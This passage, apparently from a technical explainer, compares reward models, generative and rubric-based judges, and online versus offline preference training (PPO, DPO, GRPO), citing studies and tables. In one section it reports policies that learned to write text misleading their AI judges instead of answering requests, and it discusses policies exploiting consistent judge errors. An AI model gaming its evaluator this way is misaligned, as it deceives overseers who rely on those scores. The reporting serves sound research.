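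A reward model learns to distinguish between the kinds of answer it is trained on, so ideally those answers come from the policy itself, but often they don't. Liu and colleagues used only answers from a pool of other models. Raychev and colleagues trained their judges on stories written by people, then used the judges to score stories written by a language model. The policy also changes as it trains, so some teams collect new comparisons between rounds. An AI judge may also favour whichever answer comes first, and the usual precaution is to train it on every pair in both orders.

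### A number, a verdict or marks against a rubric

The scalar reward model described earlier reads an answer once and outputs a number. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to generate text and uses it to write a judgement, sometimes after reasoning. It can score one answer at a time or pick the better of two.

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward. Liu and colleagues' judges rate each answer from 0 to 9, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If a judge gives a 7 a probability of 60% and an 8 a probability of 40%, the reward is 7.4. Two answers whose most likely rating is 7 can therefore receive different rewards.

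Training data usually contains the correct verdict but not the reasoning that should precede it. A judge that gives only a verdict can therefore learn by imitation, but builders often train reasoning judges by reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, which the judge receives when its verdict matches the label. With only two answers to choose between, a judge can easily guess the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' written critiques with people's critiques of the same answers. Among correct verdicts, 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet came with a critique that was wrong or that raised minor points and missed the real fault. These percentages are rough, because another model made the comparisons and Wang and colleagues checked its accuracy on only 49 examples. Their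 remedy is to give the judge extra reward when a correct verdict comes with a critique that resembles the human one.

A rubric breaks the judgement into a set of weighted criteria for a prompt, as Shan and Shao (2026) define it in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Some systems apply one fixed list of principles to every prompt, while others write new criteria for each. A principle such as "Avoid harm" applies to every prompt but gives no specific guidance on ibuprofen. A rubric for the headache question can give that guidance, but a person or a model has to write it.

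Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues use the scoring rule of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. Let $v_j$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_j$ be the weight, which is negative for faults:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Suppose the headache rubric gives 5 points for stating the daily limit, 7 for listing the warning signs, 3 for asking about other medicines, and −8 for advising a dose above the limit. Answer B states the limit and the warning signs, so it scores 12/15 = 0.8. Answer C, the refusal, scores 0, and answer A, which doubles the dose, scores −8/15 = −0.53.

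PRBench has a variant that rescales scores to run from 0 to 1, which would give B 0.87, C 0.35 and A 0. Under GRPO the two versions produce the same advantages, because GRPO normalises the scores for each prompt. Under PPO the advantages differ, because the gap between B and A shrinks from 1.33 to 0.87 while the KL penalty stays the same. The same $\beta$ therefore restrains the policy more.

### Scalar and generative models on fixed tests

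Wang and colleagues also tested scalar and generative reward models on seven collections of human preferences. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly, averaged over the collections.

| Reward model | 7–8 billion parameters | 32 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar (four public models) | 65.7, 67.7, 68.7 | – | 71.8 |
| Generative, trained on verdicts (RM-R1) | 57.6 | 70.4 | – |
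| Generative, trained on verdicts (RRM) | 58.9 | 70.1 | – |
| Generative, trained on verdicts and critiques | 64.8 | 73.0 | – |
| Starting point of the generative models | 52.1 | 66.7 | – |

(The paper reports 64.8 for its own small model, though the seven scores it lists average 63.4. Either way, the order is the same.)

Every scalar reward model beat every generative one at the small size. The best scalar score rose by only 3 points from that size to 70 billion parameters, while the generative models gained 8 to 13 points between 7 and 32 billion. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative models benefit more from size.

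The data support a weaker claim, because the top row isn't a controlled test of size. The scalar models come from different teams with different training data, and only one has 70 billion parameters. In the last row, the models used as starting points for the generative judges scored almost 15 points higher at the larger size than at the smaller, before anyone trained them to judge. The small one was a poor judge to begin with, which may account for much of the gap at 7 billion. The 70-billion scalar model also beat two of the three 32-billion generative ones. A team limited to a small reward model has good reason to choose a scalar one. For large models, this comparison shows at most a slight advantage for generative ones.

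In a further test, Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, one against their critique-trained judge and one against a judge trained on verdicts alone. Averaged over four AI evaluators, the policy trained against the critique-trained judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. This is evidence for training judges on critiques, but not for choosing generative reward models over scalar ones, because neither judge was scalar.

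### Nemotron 3 Nano's judge

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a large generative judge in production use. The judge started as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an Alibaba reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active per token. The policy has 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active, so the judge is about seven times larger by either count.

The judge reads a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and then gives three numbers. Two are helpfulness scores, $\hat h_1$ and $\hat h_2$, from 1 to 5. The other is a ranking $\hat s$ from 1 (answer 1 is far better) to 6 (answer 2 is far better). NVIDIA trained it with GRPO on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preference judgements, together with votes from the public Chatbot Arena site and synthetic safety examples. The reward measures how far its numbers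 are from the labels $h_1$, $h_2$ and $s$:

$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |\hat h_1 - h_1| - |\hat h_2 - h_2| - |\hat s - s|$$

where $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format. If the labels are 5, 2 and 1 and the judge outputs 4, 2 and 2, its reward is −2. Guessing three numbers is harder than guessing one of two letters, which should reduce the lucky verdicts that Wang and colleagues found, though NVIDIA did not test for them.

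During policy training, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compares them two at a time. $N$ answers form $N(N-1)/2$ possible pairs, so doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the work of comparing them all. NVIDIA instead arranges the answers in a ring and compares each with its neighbour: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on, and finally 16 with 1. Each answer then appears in two comparisons, once in first place and once in second, which offsets any bias towards a position. An answer's base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. If a pair ties on helpfulness, the ranking separates them. For example, a ranking of 2 adds 1.5 to the first answer's score and subtracts 1.5 from the second's.

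| Answers per prompt | Comparisons in a ring | Comparisons of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 |

With 128 prompts in a batch, the ring requires 2,048 judgements per training step, while comparing all pairs would require 15,360. For each judgement, a model with seven times the policy's active parameters writes a passage of reasoning. Liu and colleagues, who drew 8 answers per prompt, found that training took about six times as long with a judge that compared all pairs as with one that scored each answer on its own.

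The ring's drawback is that an answer's reward depends on two judgements instead of 15, and on which neighbours it happened to get. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, built their judge from the same 235-billion-parameter model and also drew 16 answers per prompt, but they ran all 120 comparisons to get a cleaner signal. Their preference training lasted only about 30 steps, so it needed roughly 460,000 comparisons in total. Neither team published a test of the ring against all pairs, so it is unknown how much the extra comparisons help. Both teams add a length adjustment to the reward.

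### A more accurate judge can train a worse policy

This effort assumes that a judge with better test scores trains a better policy. Raychev and colleagues tested the assumption on creative writing. Since people could not rate every story, they used the 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes as the ground truth and called it the Gold evaluator. It relabelled about 21,800 further pairs of human stories. They used these labels to train smaller judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each in two versions. The answer-only version learned by imitation to output A or B, while the thinking version learned by GRPO to reason before answering.

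Each judge was then used to train a policy of between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters through online DPO. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the software dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, for about 460 steps, the Gold evaluator compared the policy's stories with those of other policies. These comparisons produced Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

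On the fixed test of human stories, the thinking judges were more accurate at every size. In training, the order mostly reversed:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of answer-only in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
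| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. Policies trained by thinking judges also fell further from their peak by the end of the run, dropping 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges. A 4-billion-parameter thinking judge was more accurate after 300 training steps (82.3%) than after 250 (79.2%), but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

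A judge's size predicted the result of training more reliably than its accuracy did. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, larger answer-only judges gave better results, up to 14 billion parameters. Results improved less steadily with the size of the thinking judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy counts errors without regard to where they fall. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's preference for the better story, in log-probability relative to the reference model. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ with the right label and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ with the wrong one, and the gradients differ by

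$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta$$

The damage from a wrong label therefore depends on the pair, and two judges with the same number of errors can push the policy in different directions. The pairs that matter are made up of the policy's own stories, which the fixed test doesn't contain. Raychev and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason but did not measure it.

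There are strong reasons to be cautious about the headline result. The Gold evaluator is an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share the answer-only judges' preferences. When a different and larger model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the answer-only policy's story 42 times, close to chance. The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as in whether they reason. A high rating also didn't guarantee good writing. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line.

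Liu and colleagues got the opposite result. They used gpt-oss-120b, which does reason, as their stand-in for the truth. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge over-optimised, scoring near-perfectly with its own judge while its scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with both. Yet on the fixed test, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). A rubric written by gpt-oss-120b raised the non-reasoning judge's agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent the over-optimisation.

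The two studies' results may differ because Liu and colleagues' successful judges had first imitated gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies trained against those judges also over-optimised. In both studies, the judges that did best were the ones most like the evaluator. These results are therefore weak evidence on whether a judge should reason, but much better evidence that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor way to choose between reasonably good judges.

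### How much error training tolerates

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues found the same loose relation with rubrics. They used twelve AI models as judges to train Qwen3 policies with GRPO on medical, legal and financial tasks, then had the three frontier models named above grade the results. These are some of the outcomes for an 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench's hard tasks:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the frontier models | Policy's final score |
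|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models almost equally often, but one doubled the policy's score and the other halved it. The cause of the drop is unknown. LFM2 24B, whose accuracy was near chance, improved the 8-billion-parameter policy but ruined a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose answers to HealthBench prompts shrank to about one token.

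Agreement can mislead because GRPO uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt. A judge that wrongly credits every answer with listing the warning signs raises all the scores equally, which leaves the advantages unchanged. But if it makes that mistake for only one answer in eight, it rewards the wrong answer.

Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 to grade 1,000 HealthBench tasks, against $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 marking one criterion at a time. Averaged over the three fields, policies trained with Gemma scored one point out of 100 lower than those trained with the best judge tested. However, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues singled out Gemma after seeing the results, never trained a policy with Claude Opus 4.6, and did not test for errors that a policy can exploit.

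Random errors are the easier case. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 374 short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the unit-test results. In the main experiment, they reversed every result for a whole group of answers with probability $p$. Reversing the results reverses the advantages, so the average advantage is

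$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

With an error rate of 20%, the learning signal keeps its direction and 60% of its size, while at 50% no signal remains. The measured losses are consistent with this. They were less than 1 point at error rates up to 20% and 2 points at 30%, and performance fell sharply from 40%. With so few runs, the true loss at 20% could be as much as 2.9 points. At a 10% error rate, reversing the results of single answers did more harm than reversing those of whole groups, because it changes which answer in the group looks best.

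The experiment drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the policy had no stable pattern to learn, whereas an AI judge's errors can be consistent enough for the policy to exploit. When the same team replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of tests the code passed peaked at 0.70 and then fell. That share peaked at 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and at 0.90 with the real tests.

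Random errors of 20% would leave the better answers ahead, but a consistent error can have a much larger effect, as the exact solution to the training objective given earlier shows. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers contain a feature that wrongly earns an extra point, and all answers otherwise score the same. This flaw would hardly show on a fixed test. The ideal policy uses the feature in 2.7% of its answers at $\beta = 1$ and in 99.6% at $\beta = 0.1$. A real run may stop well short of that optimum, but every training step pushes towards it, and more samples only make the push more precise.

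Liu and colleagues' best-rated policies, for example, had learned to write text that misleads AI judges instead of answering the request. The trick worked on gpt-oss-120b, which was not used directly to train the policy, and on GPT-4.1, which rated one 8-billion-parameter policy above far stronger models on a public creative-writing benchmark. Rewriting the judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop gpt-oss-120b from rewarding it. Liu and colleagues discovered the trick by reading more than 100 of the policy's answers, all of which used the same strategy.

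## What training on fresh samples gains over a fixed dataset

Generating answers throughout training is slow and expensive. A team could avoid this by scoring one collection of answers at the start, or by running DPO on the labelled pairs it already has. The risk is that the data stays fixed while the policy changes during training.

### Mistakes the dataset does not contain

The labelled pairs for the headache question come from an early model. Training might teach the policy to stop recommending a double dose (answer A), but the policy might then start telling people to take naproxen alongside their ibuprofen (answer D), which is also unsafe. No pair in the dataset includes D, so offline training cannot directly discourage it. In online training, the policy generates D, the reward model scores it, and a low score makes D less likely.

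A fixed dataset can fail badly here, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to the good answer B, 0.45 to A and 0.05 to D, and the dataset contains only one judgement, that B is better than A.

| Policy | B | A | D | DPO loss at $\beta = 1$ | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0 |
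| Mostly B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Mostly D | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.01 | 2.43 |

The DPO loss is lowest for the policy that gives D, the dangerous new answer, nine times in ten, because the loss depends only on how much more likely B has become relative to A. PPO's objective also takes D into account. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty lowers the objective for this "mostly D" policy by only 0.24 points, so most of the reduction has to come from the reward model giving D a low score.

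Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that under idealised conditions every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it. The theorem does not show that DPO training will end up at one of those policies. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, though, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, although that answer was not in the data. The reward model also overrated some missing answers, but the KL penalty on PPO's own samples kept their probabilities low.

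### The comparisons of 2024

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons covering helpfulness and safety. They ran PPO, ordinary DPO and iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new answers, a learned reward model labels them, DPO trains the policy on the labelled answers, and the cycle repeats. The helpfulness scores are relative to an earlier public model, and higher is better.

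| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Extra SFT brought the policy closer to the answers in the dataset, and DPO improved, as expected from the mechanism above. Training on fresh answers then closed the whole safety gap with PPO, but iterative DPO remained far behind in helpfulness. The cause could be the critic, the different loss, or how often each method sampled, since PPO sampled for every batch and iterative DPO only once a round. The experiment doesn't show which. Stale data wasn't DPO's only problem, since removing the pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised its safety rate to 95.8%.

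On HH-RLHF, a collection of general dialogues, DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718 under a reward model not used in training. Repeated sampling therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared PPO's answers with iterative DPO's, PPO won 36% of cases, lost 28% and tied the rest.

The widest gaps came from programming contests. On CodeContests, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO. The reward came from test cases, so these figures, though often cited in favour of RLHF, are not evidence about learned rewards. On APPS, a second set of programming problems, the "iterative" DPO was barely online, because it sampled its programs from the base model and used the dataset's own solutions when none of them worked.

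PPO's gains also depended on careful tuning. With batches of 64 and no rescaling of advantages, PPO cut the model's success rate on the easier APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* makes a better-controlled comparison. It starts from one 13-billion-parameter model, gives both methods the same labelled pairs from five datasets, and tests the results on 11 benchmarks. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, in points. The last column also includes factual knowledge and instruction following, where the average difference was close to zero.

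| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | 0.5 | −2.7 | 12.1 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 1.0 | 1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 5.4 | 6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| Average | 1.3 | 2.9 | −2.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, but only by a little. Coding is the only category in the table where PPO scored higher every time. Its average gain in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose voters seem to like toxic answers. Training on their votes lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On truthfulness, PPO scored lower than DPO on four of the five datasets. The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of method, since DPO's average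 score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 depending on the dataset.

Online sampling also lets the policy train on prompts for which nobody has labelled any answers. Using the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K's test questions from 46% to 62%. But a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse on the GSM8K training questions than on UltraFeedback's own prompts, and adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture did not raise the overall average.

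Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also found a clear advantage for online methods. The researchers tested whether the gap arose because the offline answers had too little variety or were too poor, but neither explanation was convincing by itself. Oddly, policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two answers people preferred, but worse at writing answers.

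### The same gain without PPO

These comparisons all set PPO or another online method against an offline one, and most changed several things at once. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed only the age of the samples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the DPO loss on pairs of its own answers. One copy of the model generated the answers while another learned from them, and every $s$ updates the software copied the learner's weights to the generator. Training is fully online when $s = 1$. If the software never copies the weights, all the answers come from the starting model and training is offline. Values of $s$ between these extremes give semi-online training.

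For mathematics, the reward was verifiable, and each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. For chat, the prompts were 1,000 real requests to ChatGPT. A public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed each pair. The mathematics columns give accuracy in percent. AlpacaEval 2 (judged by GPT-4, with an adjustment for length) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o) test chat.

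| Training | Updates between copies | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never copied | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
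| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. The standard errors on Math500 are above one point, so small differences between methods could be noise. The interval mattered more in chat. Refreshing every 10 updates scored almost as well as fully online training on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard it achieved only about 40% of online training's gain over offline training. Training was unstable with an interval of 100, perhaps because the policy goes through all 1,000 prompts in 32 updates.

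GRPO scored 8 points below online DPO on one chat test and 4 points above it on the other, so neither is clearly better. Both scored well above offline DPO, although neither GRPO nor online DPO uses a critic. This is the main evidence against crediting PPO in particular with the benefits of online training. Lanchantin and colleagues did not run PPO, so a critic might still have improved the results.

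The chat gains may be somewhat inflated, because Athene-RM-8B tends to score longer answers higher and the policy's answers grew longer during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each policy to test, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. The mathematics results, which don't depend on a reward model, also show gains. If slightly old samples are good enough, a team can generate answers in parallel with the updates instead of waiting for each update to finish, which is the basis of asynchronous training.

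### Why sampling helps when it adds no information

There is something puzzling about these gains when the reward model learned from the same pairs that DPO could have used directly. The label on a new answer comes from the reward model, so it contains nothing about human preferences that wasn't already in the pairs. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, confirms that processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. (Fresh labels from people, or from a different AI judge, are new information and escape the argument.)

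Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and the two-stage method give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring functions and training optimises both perfectly. They then tried to find out which part of this result fails in practice.

One experiment compared offline and online DPO for training Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. Researchers trained a reward model and an offline DPO policy from the same fine-tuned model on the same human preferences. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both versions used the same loss and settings. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap hardly changed with the size of the preference dataset. A round of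 online training even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same labels.

Here, "online" means only that the policy wrote its own summaries once, at the start of a round, which Lanchantin and colleagues would class as offline. The experiment compares training on the policy's own answers, labelled by a reward model, with training on other models' answers, labelled by people.

Swamy and colleagues went through the usual explanations:

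- Online methods might be better at staying near the reference model. But both versions used the same form of regularisation, and earlier work had found that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO does not close the gap.
- Extra samples might make the optimisation easier, even if they are redundant. But nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the win rate.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But when all the training summaries came from a single policy, a round of online training still improved the DPO policy.
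- Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar answers. They did, but they were also more accurate than DPO's implied scores on familiar ones, which this explanation leaves unexplained.

None of these tests is conclusive, and several causes may act together. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that there is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer can be easier to learn than producing one. In their example of a maze, a model can recognise a good route once it has learned only that the route must reach the exit without crossing a wall, but it has to learn which way to turn in every cell to produce one. Likewise, a model may need relatively few comparisons to learn that a good reply about headaches lists the warning signs, and many more to learn which word should come next in every half-finished reply.

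On this account, the reward model learns the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that satisfies it. DPO searches for the policy directly, among a much larger set of candidates. Sampling adds no information about preferences, but it does the computation needed to get from the rule to a policy that writes answers satisfying it. This would also explain why DeepMind's offline policies were better at recognising good answers than at writing them.

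If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when writing a summary is as easy as judging one. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, and online training then gained at most about one percentage point. They also replaced the human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing that human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training gained nothing in this test, although the policy hadn't reached its limit, since another pass of offline DPO still improved it slightly.

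Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. A fixed dataset covers far more of the possible two-word summaries than of the full-length ones, so online sampling has fewer new mistakes to expose. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to estimate similarity to a reference text that isn't in its input, and a poor reward model would make online training useless whatever the reason for its usual benefit. The generation-verification gap is a plausible explanation, with some evidence from one task and fairly small models.

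### When a separate reward model wins and when it loses

The gap gives a reason to train a separate reward model, but only if that model is good. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when one of the two models can't represent the right answer. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

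| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the ideal policy** | Two-stage training and DPO are equally good | DPO is as good or better |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage training is as good or better | Either can win |

Only the lower left case favours RLHF. With an accurate reward model, reinforcement learning finds the best policy that the limited model can represent. DPO instead finds the policy whose implied scores best fit the comparisons, which may be a worse one. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, so fresh samples don't necessarily help. In the upper right case, two-stage training optimises a flawed reward, while DPO doesn't need a reward model. When both models are limited in exactly the same way, two-stage training does as well as offline DPO, and online DPO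 can beat both.

Shi and colleagues find another advantage for reward models when data is finite. DPO's score for a token has to account for everything the token might lead to, so a simple preference can become a complicated target. In their example, an answer has two tokens and its reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error can shrink to roughly $k \log d / n$, while DPO's is at least of the order of $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the first figure is about a third of the second, ignoring constants.

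The result relies on an estimator that limits the number of features it uses, which is hard to compute at scale. The guarantee for a more practical estimator is too weak to show an advantage over DPO in the range where DPO's lower bound applies. Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019 with 774 million parameters, were consistent with the result. With between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, the reward model's lead over DPO's implied reward was larger when there were fewer comparisons. Shi and colleagues also reproduced the wins and losses in the table with this model by freezing parts of the policy or the reward model.

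This helps explain conflicting results. Shi and colleagues suggest that DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper's sentiment test because PPO had a weak reward model, and that PPO did well in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* because it had a good one. They proposed this explanation after the results were known, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

### Fresh samples and forgetting

Training a model on a new task often damages its older abilities, but online training seems to damage them less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. They trained dozens of versions of each so that they could compare models that were equally good at the new task. The GRPO models kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost more as they got better at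 the new task.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same with larger models. These are their results for two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, where SFT used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter model. A negative loss means the other abilities improved slightly.

| Model and new task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
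|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

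The KL penalty was probably not the cause, since Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use one, and removing it made little difference in Chen and colleagues' runs except for Llama on following instructions. GRPO's way of computing advantages wasn't responsible either. A simpler algorithm without it learned less but mostly forgot just as little. Forgetting depended on whose answers the model trained on. SFT on the starting model's own correct answers still caused forgetting, but SFT caused little or none when Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The samples again had to be fairly fresh but not perfectly so.

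Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model from its starting point. A model that learns from its own answers moves to a nearby solution, whereas learning from someone else's answers may move it much further. In their language-model experiments, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a toy problem with images of digits, it accounted for 96%. There they could also work out which set of labels was closest to the original model's behaviour, and SFT on those fixed labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Sampling online is therefore only one way to stay close to the original model. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments.

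These studies are weak evidence for choosing PPO with a learned reward over DPO, because their baseline is SFT, their rewards are verifiable, and they use no critic. The closest comparison with DPO is a single test in which Shenfeld and colleagues ran SimPO, an offline preference method without a reference model, on answers that the model being trained had not generated. That model forgot roughly as much as one trained with SFT.

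A learned reward may also undo the benefit of fresh samples. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO on chat prompts lowered the model's accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. The samples were as fresh as possible, but the reward did nothing to preserve the model's mathematical ability. Training on chat and mathematics together gave an accuracy of 57.3%.

### Which choice the evidence supports

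| Comparison | Answers used in training | Source of the preferences | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | Fresh against fixed | Reward model against direct labels | PPO only |
| PPO against iterative DPO on dialogue | Fresh every batch against every round | Reward model in both | PPO only |
| Online DPO against offline DPO on Llama 3.1 | Fresh against the starting model's | Same in both | Neither |
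| Online DPO against GRPO | Fresh in both | Same in both | Neither |
| GRPO against SFT | Fresh against fixed | Automatic check against worked answers | Neither |

Only the comparison of online and offline DPO on Llama 3.1 isolates one of the three choices, and it shows a large gain from sampling online. A separate reward model can make better use of limited preference comparisons, but only if it is accurate on the answers the policy comes to write. None of this evidence isolates the effect of the critic. The critic may explain part of PPO's lead over iterative DPO in 2024, but a fair test would compare PPO with online DPO using the same reward model and equally fresh samples.

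## What more data, compute and rounds of training gain

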